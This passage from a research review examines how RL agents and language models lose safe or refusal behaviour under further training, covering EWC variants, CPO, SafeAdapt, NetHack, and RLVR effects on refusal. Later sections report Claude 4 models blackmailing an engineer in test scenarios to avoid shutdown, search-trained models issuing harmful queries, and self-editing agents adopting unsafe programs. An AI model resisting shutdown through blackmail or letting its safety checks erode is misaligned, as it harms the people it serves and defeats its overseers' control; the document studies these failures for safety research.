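where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its saved value, Fᵢ is its importance, and k sets the overall strength of the protection. The effect is like attaching each weight to its old value with a spring, with stiffer springs for more important weights. To estimate importance, the algorithm takes recorded actions from the old task and calculates how much a small change in the weight would alter the log-probability of each one. It then squares these slopes and averages them.

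In the original test of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a deep Q-network trained on ten Atari games in turn. Its score on each game was capped at 1, which meant human-level play. Without EWC, its total over the ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned to play several of them, though not as well as ten separate networks did.

The two-weight example from the beginning shows how this can preserve avoidance. The target in the safe state rose from 1 to 12, which raised the estimate at the cliff edge from −10 to +1. Suppose k is 1 and the algorithm measures importance in the safe state, where the input to w1 is 1. The importance of w1 is then 1, and w1 settles at 6.5, halfway between its old value and the new target. The estimate at the edge becomes 6.5 − 11 = −4.5, so the agent still retreats. But its estimate for the safe state is also 6.5 instead of 12.

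The calculated importance of w2 is 0 because its input in the safe state is 0. This is harmless until a later task takes the agent to a state where that input is not 0. Training could then change w2 freely, which would also change the estimate at the edge.

Larger networks may have the same weakness. Coursey and colleagues measured each weight's importance over the last 20 episodes of each task, and the follow-up used only the last episode. By then, a careful agent rarely gets close to danger, so weights that matter only near a hazard can look unimportant. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC can misjudge importance even in ordinary game-playing. They disturbed a trained network only in ways that EWC estimated would not affect its output. The agent's score fell as much as when they disturbed all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance.

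### Two ways to add safety, and a rival

EWC protects old behaviour whether or not it is safe, so the researchers tried two ways of taking cost into account. Both train the agent with PPO.

Safe EWC changes the reward and leaves the weight protection as it is:

reward = task reward − 5 × cost

Coursey and colleagues chose the factor of 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost that an agent trained with PPO and EWC reached. If we ignore effort, the cheetah earns about 3.2 per step by running at the speed limit, so after the penalty, it would earn more by breaking the limit only at speeds above 8.2 metres per second.

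Cost-Fisher EWC changes the importance estimates and leaves the reward unchanged. It divides each recorded step's contribution by 1 plus its cost, so a safe step counts in full, a step above the speed limit counts for half, and a step with the mug flat on the table counts for 1/91. This weakens the penalty for changing weights that produced costly actions, so later training can change them. However, that training still rewards only the task, so it doesn't encourage safer actions.

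The main rival from safety research is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed for a single, unchanging environment. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and are predicted to keep cost within a limit. The predictions come from the current policy's own data. Achiam and colleagues prove that an update can exceed the limit by at most

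√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest change in policy allowed, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this comes to about 1,400 times ε, which is a loose guarantee even in one environment. It does not carry over to a new task, where the old predictions of cost may be wrong, and CPO has no mechanism for remembering earlier tasks.

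### What the agents kept and what it cost

The table shows results from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, averaged over five runs and all the tasks in each sequence, with standard deviations for cost. The forgetting score is the drop in performance between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the agent's total improvement on that task, so a score of 0 means performance didn't drop.

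| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| PPO with λ | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| PPO with PID-controlled λ | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
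| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

On the cheetah, CPO kept cost low but lost more than half of its improvement between visits. Safe EWC forgot much less. Its lower average cost could be due to chance, since the standard deviation is larger than the average, but the difference is clearer on the intact cheetah (433 against 832) and the ant (312 against 886). Cost-Fisher EWC had nearly as high a cost as PPO with ordinary EWC. An eighth method, which replayed old experience, had the lowest forgetting score on the cheetah (0.173), but its reward was only 505, so it had learned little to forget.

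Results for single tasks are less stable. With the cheetah's front leg missing, Safe EWC's cost was 17 and CPO's was 630 in the 2025 study. In the follow-up, which used newly tuned settings, Safe EWC's cost was 359 and CPO's was 39.

On the arm, Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. The factor of 5 may be much too large here. The researchers derived it from the robots with speed limits, and on the arm it subtracts 450 from the reward for every step that the mug lies flat. For four of the seven methods, the standard deviation is more than one and a half times the average, as might happen if a few runs with many fallen mugs dominated the totals.

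The absolute violation totals are hard to interpret. Plain PPO ended with a reward of about 3,900 per episode on the intact cheetah. If episodes lasted the usual 1,000 steps, the cheetah's average speed was well above the limit, and a million steps should have produced hundreds of thousands of violations. The reported total is about 20,000, probably because it adds up logged averages instead of counting every step. That would not affect comparisons between methods that used the same logging.

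The experiments also don't show how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC. Adding EWC to PPO left the cheetah's forgetting score unchanged at 0.242. Adding the penalty to the reward then lowered the score to 0.180 and the cost from 6,423 to 393. No agent trained with the same penalty but without EWC, so the penalty might account for nearly all of the improvement. Because the penalty applies during every task, a Safe EWC agent can relearn caution each time instead of remembering it. Coursey and colleagues suggest that forgetting may also be low because the penalty leads the agent to settle sooner on a slower, steadier way of running.

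### A forgetting score that leaves out safety

The forgetting score measures reward on the cheetah and ant, and success on the arm. It does not measure whether an agent still obeys the safety rule. On the cheetah, the score can even improve when the agent forgets the rule. For example, if an agent finishes one visit to a task running at 3 metres per second, then forgets the speed limit and returns running at 4, its reward rises. Its forgetting score is therefore negative, which normally indicates that learning other tasks has helped.

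A low score can also mean that the agent never learned the task. On the arm, the success rate of PPO with PID-controlled λ changed by no more than about one percentage point on any task. Its score of −0.618 looks like a large improvement between visits because the scoring method divides this small change by an equally small total improvement.

A researcher could measure forgetting of safety by applying the same idea to cost. They would save the policy at the end of a visit to a task, then compare its cost on that task with the later policy's cost, measured before retraining begins. The follow-up's formal problem definition includes a limit on cost in earlier tasks, but its cost figures add up violations during training, so they mix forgotten caution with mistakes made while learning something new.

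*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) measures safety on the old task directly. In Frozen Lake, one of its grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes are in different places in the second task. The agent starts with a policy that is safe at every square next to a hole. After training it on the second task, the researchers return it to the first, count how many of those squares it would still leave safely, and check whether it completes an episode without falling in.

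On a four-by-four lake, agents trained with EWC still chose safely at 94% of these squares, but only 60% of their episodes were safe, because one bad choice on the route makes the whole episode unsafe. With ordinary retraining, 10% of episodes were safe. In a second grid world, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, agents lost safe behaviour in 7% of the critical states on average, yet every test episode was safe. Counting accidents would not have revealed this loss, because the agents did not happen to pass through the affected states.

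### Why does cost jump when the task changes?

CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC's cost did not jump. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* suggests that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes, but also says that the change in conditions seems to have triggered the first violations.

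The second explanation fits the first jump better. The switch itself does not change the network's weights, so the new reward cannot have made the agent forget anything before it acts in the first episode. If it knocks over the mug in that episode, its caution around the faucet has not carried over to an arm movement it had not practised. Violations that appear only after further updates could come from forgetting, from trying out new movements, or from CPO's outdated predictions of cost.

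Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that the critical risk often lies in this period, while an agent is still detecting a change and adapting to it. His method forecasts changes and compares how fast the agent would need to adapt with how fast it has adapted before. If the change is likely to be too fast, the method tightens the safety limits in advance. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, it produced fewer violations than fixed limits did. This supports the idea that a change can cause violations even when the agent has forgotten nothing, though it doesn't explain CPO's behaviour.

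The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised the button task and had since trained for 4 million steps on the drawer and the faucet. Even so, it may have forgotten how to push the button rather than how to avoid the mug. CPO's success on the button fell by an average of 24 percentage points between visits, with large differences between runs, and this loss of skill could itself make the arm hit the mug.

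Total costs on the button task also complicate the comparison with Safe EWC. Safe EWC had no jump, but its total was 42,172, compared with 8,388 for CPO. Plain PPO, which ignores the mug, totaled only 4,296 and pushed the button successfully every time. An arm that goes straight to the button may seldom touch the mug, so low cost here is weak evidence that an agent has learned to avoid it. Jumps are also not specific to CPO, since in another comparison from the same study, violations rose at the start of tasks for all three methods shown, including Safe EWC.

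Saved copies of the network could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could save the policy at the end of the first round of button training. When the button task returns, the researcher could run the saved and current policies on the same episodes, with learning switched off. If only the current policy knocks over the mug, the agent has forgotten something. If it also knocks over the mug in episodes where it pushes the button successfully, lost skill is a less likely explanation. For the first switch, running the faucet policy on the button task before any update would measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

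### A penalty that may have had no effect

The follow-up also tested whether the cost penalty has to be in the reward. One version of Safe EWC left the reward unchanged and added 5 times the cost to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. On the cheetah, this version had exactly the same results as PPO with EWC and no safety penalty, with a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, a forgetting score of 0.242 and a cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4.

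The exact agreement in every figure, including the standard deviations, suggests that the cost term did not affect training. The study instead suggests that the term was too weak compared with the reward and the EWC term, in which case a larger factor should help.

PPO makes costly actions less likely when the cost is subtracted from the reward, but adding a recorded cost directly to the loss has no effect on training. If the cost in a batch of data is 3, the penalty adds 15 to the loss whatever the network's weights are. This raises the loss without changing its slope, and training uses only the slope. With the same random seeds, the agent would learn exactly what it would have learned without the penalty, even if the penalty were 1,000 times larger.

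This is an inference from the matching figures and the description of the penalty. A copying error in the table would also produce matching figures, and rerunning the published code with a much larger factor would help distinguish the two explanations. If the inference is right, the test shows only that this form of penalty had no effect. To have an effect, a penalty in the loss would have to depend on the policy's action probabilities, as it does in the Lagrangian version of PPO.

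### Old weights can preserve only what the old policy learned

EWC pulls the network's weights back toward the values they had after earlier tasks, so if a cheetah has learned to run above the speed limit, EWC helps it keep speeding. PPO with EWC had a slightly lower safety cost than plain PPO on the cheetah, but a higher one on the ant (11,062 against 9,181) and the arm. Cost-Fisher EWC only weakens EWC's pull on the weights, whereas Safe EWC's penalty can teach the agent to be cautious before EWC starts to protect what it has learned.

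The Frozen Lake agents had learned to avoid every hole before EWC began, but EWC preserved their safety only some of the time. On lakes with a different layout, 30% of episodes were safe on a four-by-four grid, 10% on six-by-six and 12% on eight-by-eight. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a strong enough reward can always overcome EWC's penalty for changing the network's weights.

The paper's own method, SafeAdapt, replaces the springs with hard limits. Starting from the safe policy, it calculates a range for each weight such that any combination of weights within those ranges still produces a safe action next to every hole. After each training step, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. Every episode of the old task stayed safe on every lake. Performance dropped slightly, with success on the new task falling from 100% to 88% on the largest grid.

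This guarantee requires a complete list of unsafe actions and a finite number of states, and it covers only agents that always take their most probable action. The arm does not meet these conditions because its positions and movements are continuous. A less strict option for such robots would be to check that the old policy safely handles stored situations close to the mug, then measure EWC's importance scores on those situations. SafeAdapt includes a similar check and stops without retraining the old policy if it is not already safe.

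## Pre-trained agents and language models trained further on a new reward

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on a new reward. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found that forgetting old skills can ruin fine-tuning, even if developers never use the model on its old task again, because later stages of the new task often need those skills.

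### Losing a skill before the agent can use it

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a new task into two groups. "Close" states are near the start of an episode, so the agent meets them early and often. The agent reaches "far" states only once it can get through the close ones. In a video game, for example, the first level is close and the later levels are far.

Suppose an agent plays the later levels of a game well but not the first. When fine-tuning begins, all its data comes from the first level. Training on that data changes weights the agent also uses in the later levels, so it loses its skill at those levels before reaching them. Wołczyk and colleagues call this a state coverage gap. Something similar can happen to an agent that learned the whole task by copying an expert. Its small errors add up over an episode, so it seldom gets far, and correcting its play near the start damages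 its play further on.

Their simplest example has an agent that walks right to fetch an apple and then left to take it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it calculates

log-odds of moving right = w × observation + b

The agent starts with weights trained only on the way back. A push towards moving right on the way out changes w in proportion to −c and b in proportion to 1. If c is 0.5, each unit of that push raises the log-odds of moving right by 1.25 on the way out and by 0.75 on the way back, where right is the wrong direction. If c is 1, the increases are 2 and 0. As at the cliff edge, the damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. In the experiments, the agent forgot more when c was small. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, which made the agent less likely to reach the return journey early in training.

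### Three ways to protect the old policy

Wołczyk and colleagues compared three main remedies. One is EWC, which ties important weights to their old values. The other two tie the agent's behaviour to that of the old policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(old, new) = Σ old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

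The sum runs over the available actions, and it is zero when the two policies agree exactly.

In imitation on stored states, the algorithm saves states from the earlier training along with the old policy's action probabilities. During fine-tuning, it adds the average divergence between the old and current policies over these states to the loss. The alternative, which Wołczyk and colleagues call kickstarting, averages the divergence over the states the agent is visiting now, so it needs a copy of the old policy but no old data.

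They tested these remedies on NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. The pre-trained model learned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program, and scored 5,218 points. The table gives averages over 1,000 games after further training on the game score.

| Training method | Score | Dungeon level | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 6,696 |
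| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 | 7,756 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 | 16,725 |
| Fine-tuning with imitation on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 | 22,895 |
| Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty on current states | 10,588 | 2.66 | 24,436 |

Fine-tuning alone destroyed nearly everything the model had learned, and even with EWC the agent ended below its starting score. The protected agents also trained without the usual bonus for random action choices, so the protection may not explain the whole difference. Tests on individual levels are more direct. Wołczyk and colleagues started the agents in saved games from when AutoAscend had first reached dungeon level 4, and both imitation methods consistently did better there than fine-tuning alone.

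The ranking of those two methods reversed on a deeper level of the game that contains Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Early in fine-tuning, the agent's own games contained no Sokoban, so a penalty calculated from those games did little to preserve the skill. Training the agent to imitate AutoAscend's games kept it practising the puzzle. Solving Sokoban unlocks equipment that helps later but brings no immediate points, so an agent trained without either method also had a short-term reason to do other things.

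The divergence penalty failed completely on two tasks where the old policy had never learned the opening stages. In Montezuma's Revenge, the pre-trained agent knew the game only from Room 7 onwards. When it had to play from the start, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover when the agent reached that room after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its old level. Imitation on stored states and EWC both kept the success rate stable. The divergence penalty, which applies to the agent's current states, would have pulled the agent towards the old policy's behaviour in rooms that policy had never seen. Imitation did not prevent the drop when pre-training began at Room 14, however.

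In the other task, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in sequence. The pre-trained arm could do only the last two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate at the final stage had fallen to zero, though it still gave some of the correct actions there a high probability. With imitation on stored states, the arm learned to complete all four stages in 80% of attempts. Reserving a tenth of the replay buffer for old experience worked next best, followed by EWC. Fine-tuning alone performed almost the same as training from scratch.

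These experiments measured skill, so applying their results to avoidance is an inference. The protected NetHack agents lasted up to three times as many turns, so they may have kept some ability to avoid danger, but the study did not measure this separately. A danger that a careful agent never meets resembles a far state, because it is missing from the training data while the agent's response to it still depends on shared weights. But unlike the robot arm, which reaches the peg again as it improves, a careful agent meets the danger again when it fails to avoid it.

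If the inference holds, imitation on stored states should protect avoidance better than a penalty on current states. But it would also preserve avoidance that is no longer needed. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protecting a poor policy can stop it from improving, and this could happen to a policy that still avoids a bridge after it has been repaired.

### Refusal as avoidance

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, so refusing is an avoidance behaviour and complying is the danger to be avoided. They may then train the same model on a reward that depends only on whether it solves maths problems.

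Harmful requests disappear from the data in this case because the developers leave them out. The model's refusals don't cause this, since a model does not choose its prompts. The effect on training is much the same, because nothing in the new data corrects the model if it becomes more willing to comply with them.

In 2023, before the recent work on reasoning models, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the new examples looked harmless. Much of the early evidence came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead writes its own answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

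Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared training with verifiable rewards and supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights. They gave each model 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections before and after this training, and a classifier judged whether the responses were harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

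The results differ between models, which that average does not show. The table shows the share of harmful responses on the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts. "Instruct" models have already been trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct | Maths, verifiable reward | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 32B Instruct | Supervised reasoning examples (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
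| 32B Instruct | Supervised reasoning examples (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| 7B Instruct | Maths, verifiable reward | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 7B Instruct | Code, verifiable reward | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B base model | Maths, verifiable reward | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B maths model | Maths, verifiable reward (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B maths model | Maths, verifiable reward (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

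The large improvements came from a maths model that already complied with most harmful requests, so it had little refusal to forget. The Instruct models are the better test, and all three of their results with verifiable rewards got worse. The changes for the two 7B versions could be chance. The 32B model's harmful share rose by 5.8 points on the largest collection, nearly four standard errors, but barely changed on the four smaller ones. Across all five collections, it rose from about 9.8% to 13.8%.

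In Cho and colleagues' experiments, training with verifiable rewards damaged safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did, and sometimes not at all. This is narrower than their conclusion that such training maintains safety. The comparison also involves different training data, because other groups had produced the two supervised models.

### What a divergence penalty can reach

Cho and colleagues' training also penalised divergence from the earlier model. The procedure is simple:

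1. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the new training.
2. The model being trained answers a batch of new-task prompts.
3. The algorithm compares the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens in those answers, which yields an estimate of their divergence.
4. It subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a strength β, from the reward.

They prove that the best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each kind of answer by exp(expected reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a refusal and a harmful answer earn the same reward, both get the same multiplier and the refusal rate stays the same. More generally, safety does not change if success and safety are statistically independent among the model's possible answers to a prompt.

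The objective averages only over prompts in the training data, so it specifies no best answer for a harmful request that never appears there. The proof treats each prompt as if training could set its answer separately, as in a table, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt.

A two-weight model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that

log-odds of answering = w1 + h·w2

where h is 0 for a maths problem and 1 for a harmful request. With w1 = 3 and w2 = −6, the model answers 95% of maths problems and 5% of harmful requests, and refuses the rest. The new reward is 1 for answering a maths problem and 0 for refusing. If β is 1/3, the formula raises the log-odds on maths by 1/β, from 3 to 6. Training on maths can change only w1, so w1 rises to 6. The log-odds for a harmful request rise from −3 to 0, and the model now answers half of them.

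On maths problems, the new model diverges from the old one by only 0.04. On harmful requests, it diverges by 0.86, more than 20 times as much, but the penalty never includes that figure because the batch contains no such requests. (These figures use the usual form for language models, which weights each term by the new probability instead of the old one.)

The penalty still has some indirect effect. At β = 1.25, w1 rises only to 3.8, and the model answers 10% of harmful requests instead of 50%, but also slightly fewer maths problems. A more direct solution is to calculate the divergence on stored harmful requests as well. Training could then settle on w1 = 6 and w2 = −9, which gives the full improvement on maths and leaves refusal unchanged. This is the language-model version of imitation on stored states, and the Sokoban result suggests why it might work better.

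### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 or less, which is far too weak to restrain the two-weight model, so something else probably limited the damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that on-policy training itself keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour.

They illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any even digit for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose the network outputs "4" 70% of the time and "8" 30% of the time for an image of an even digit. Both answers earn the full reward, so reinforcement learning creates no pressure to change the proportions. Supervised training on examples always labeled "8" would force a large change without making the network any more accurate.

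Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, rewarding correct answers and using no divergence penalty. The model learned the new tasks, and its scores on six general benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered the benchmark scores far more. To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Methods that trained on the model's own answers forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

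They also found that divergence from the original model on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. In the digit experiment, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while a measure of weight changes similar to the one that EWC penalises accounted for only 58%. Among language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

This is the best evidence that limiting divergence on new-task prompts can protect behaviour elsewhere. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why the relationship holds, and none of their benchmarks measures refusal. Even if the correlation holds across general skills, one behaviour could erode while the rest survive, as happens in the two-weight model.

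The NetHack agent seems to contradict their findings, since it also trained on its own experience but forgot almost everything. The size of the change required may explain the difference. A language model that already solves some maths problems can improve by giving more weight to answers it already produces, whereas an agent that has to learn the opening rooms of Montezuma's Revenge has no good policy close to its old one. If so, on-policy training tends to keep the change small when a small change is enough, but protects less against forgetting when the new task requires a large one.

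### Models that still refuse but search for harmful material

A model can also keep refusing requests on an ordinary test but lose related caution elsewhere. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the correct one and the output had the right format. The training objective included a divergence penalty.

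When the researchers then gave the models harmful requests, refusal scores before and after this training differed by less than one point out of 100. Qwen's score fell from 92.5 to 91.8. The models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for instance by looking up the legal consequences of a crime.

A harder test made the models begin searching before they could refuse. This lowered the scores of the original models too, but the retrained ones did much worse. The safety of their search queries was up to 68.6% lower for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama. The retrained models often then made several harmful searches in a row.

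Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the old training and the new reward. A search that closely matches the question tends to find the answer, so the reward strengthens the habit of searching for whatever the user asked. That habit is useful on harmless questions, but it carried over to harmful requests, even though the models were never rewarded for harmful searches. As training proceeded, the models answered more questions correctly, but their searches became less safe.

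Yang and colleagues' remedy added no harmful requests to the new training data. They compared the original model's internal activity under different conditions to find a direction associated with harmful searches, then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query moved the model in that direction. Within 200 training steps, this restored the original level of search safety without reducing accuracy, and it used 0.3% more computation. The method still depends on stored examples of harmful requests, since finding the direction took 600 harmful instructions, but it uses them only once, and the resulting penalty works on ordinary questions.

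### Mixing safety training into the new task

Developers can also keep harmful requests in the training data and continue to reward the right response to them. *Self-ReSET* describes a suitable reward. A separate verifier judges whether a response is safe and whether it is a refusal. The response earns a reward of 1 only if it is safe and meets a condition against unnecessary refusals. Without that condition, a model could earn the full reward by refusing every request.

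In a mixed run, each batch contains mostly prompts for the new task, plus some harmful requests and some harmless ones. The algorithm scores each of the model's answers with the reward for that type of prompt, then uses all the results in one update. The model therefore keeps receiving harmful requests, however well it has learned to handle them. Harmful answers during training don't reach users, so training can correct them without a real accident.

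Successful avoidance can still weaken this signal. GRPO, a popular algorithm for such training, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the rewards within that group. If all the answers are safe refusals with a reward of 1, the rewards don't differ and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and gives eight answers to each prompt, only about 8% of the groups for harmful requests will contain a failure. With 26 harmful requests in a batch of 256, that is about two useful groups per update. If refusal erodes, failures become more common and the signal grows, so the method corrects a decline after it starts. A divergence penalty on the same harmful requests can oppose the decline before any failure appears.

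The mix also has to cover the situations in which the model will work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, but in the scenarios the model acted through tools. The researchers retrained the base model behind one of them, Claude Sonnet 4. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the safety prompts, the model improved faster on such tests, by a small but significant amount, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

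The content of the examples mattered more than their resemblance to the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of models declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include the reasons for declining reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved results on a broader safety assessment.

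### Does the earlier training last?

Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether such gains survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training. The other three were also trained on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and two of those were trained on extra conversations about safety or values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout.

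This result is encouraging, but every reinforcement learning task in the run rewarded harmless behaviour, so the run can't show what happens under a reward that ignores safety. Kutasov and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the original blackmail problem did not come from training on other abilities. The run supports that conclusion only weakly, because it included no such training.

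Anthropic also reports that every main Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Those models went through Anthropic's full training process, which mixes safety tasks with others. Their results suggest that this mix works on this test, but don't show whether the earlier lessons would last without continued safety training.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. The improvements persisted under adversarial pressure, but resisting a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour doesn't show that a model would keep its good behaviour through thousands of updates on another reward.

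A direct experiment would train each of Kutasov and colleagues' four versions on maths alone. Researchers could compare copies trained with no protection, a divergence penalty on maths prompts, the same penalty on both maths prompts and stored harmful requests, and a mixed safety reward. Regularly measuring harmful answers in conversation and with tools would show which safe behaviour weakens first and whether any method prevents this.

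### When an agent rewrites its own instructions

An agent can lose safe behaviour even if its weights never change. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), language models played small games using written instructions. After every three episodes, the model reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions, which were its only memory from one round to the next.

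In Boat Race, the agent moves around a track for 20 steps. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for entering certain tiles clockwise. A hidden safety score rises by 1 for each clockwise move and falls by 1 for each counterclockwise move. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started by going clockwise, which gave the best safety score of 20. When it revised its instructions using reward alone, its safety score fell to 0 after one revision and to −10 after two.

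Gallego describes this as the agent learning to exploit the reward, but the agent's visible reward also fell, from 10 to 0 and then to −5. Its changes made it worse by both measures, so it was not giving up a safe habit in exchange for more reward. The feedback was also misleading, because the agent received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the unsafe ones.

The decline did not happen in every run. Claude's final safety score ranged from −11 to 20 across three runs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a median score of 12 and ranged from −16 to 20. When Claude received a warning after each dangerous step, its score stayed at 20 in all three runs. In a test with a single warning count per episode, its score briefly fell to −10, then recovered after the next revision. In a different game, where a dangerous item visibly ruined the agent's reward, the agent learned to avoid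 the item from reward alone.

Claude's weights did not change, so catastrophic forgetting cannot explain its decline. Restoring the original instructions would bring back the original policy, and a person can read each revision before the agent uses it. When a network loses its avoidance of danger, there is no comparable record of the earlier policy unless someone saved a copy of the network.

Old versions and old test results can go out of date, however. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check whether an action is authorised. Some edits saved time by storing an earlier permission, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could be withdrawn elsewhere without the program detecting it. The original, slower program still worked because it checked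 permission every time.

In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because of its old test scores, even though its archive contained a correct one. Retesting the archive under the new rules removed all 22 failures on the main tests, though three runs still failed on a separate set. In another experiment, a rule change made every saved program invalid, so going back to an earlier version did not help. The system had to stop acting until an edit produced a program that passed the current tests.
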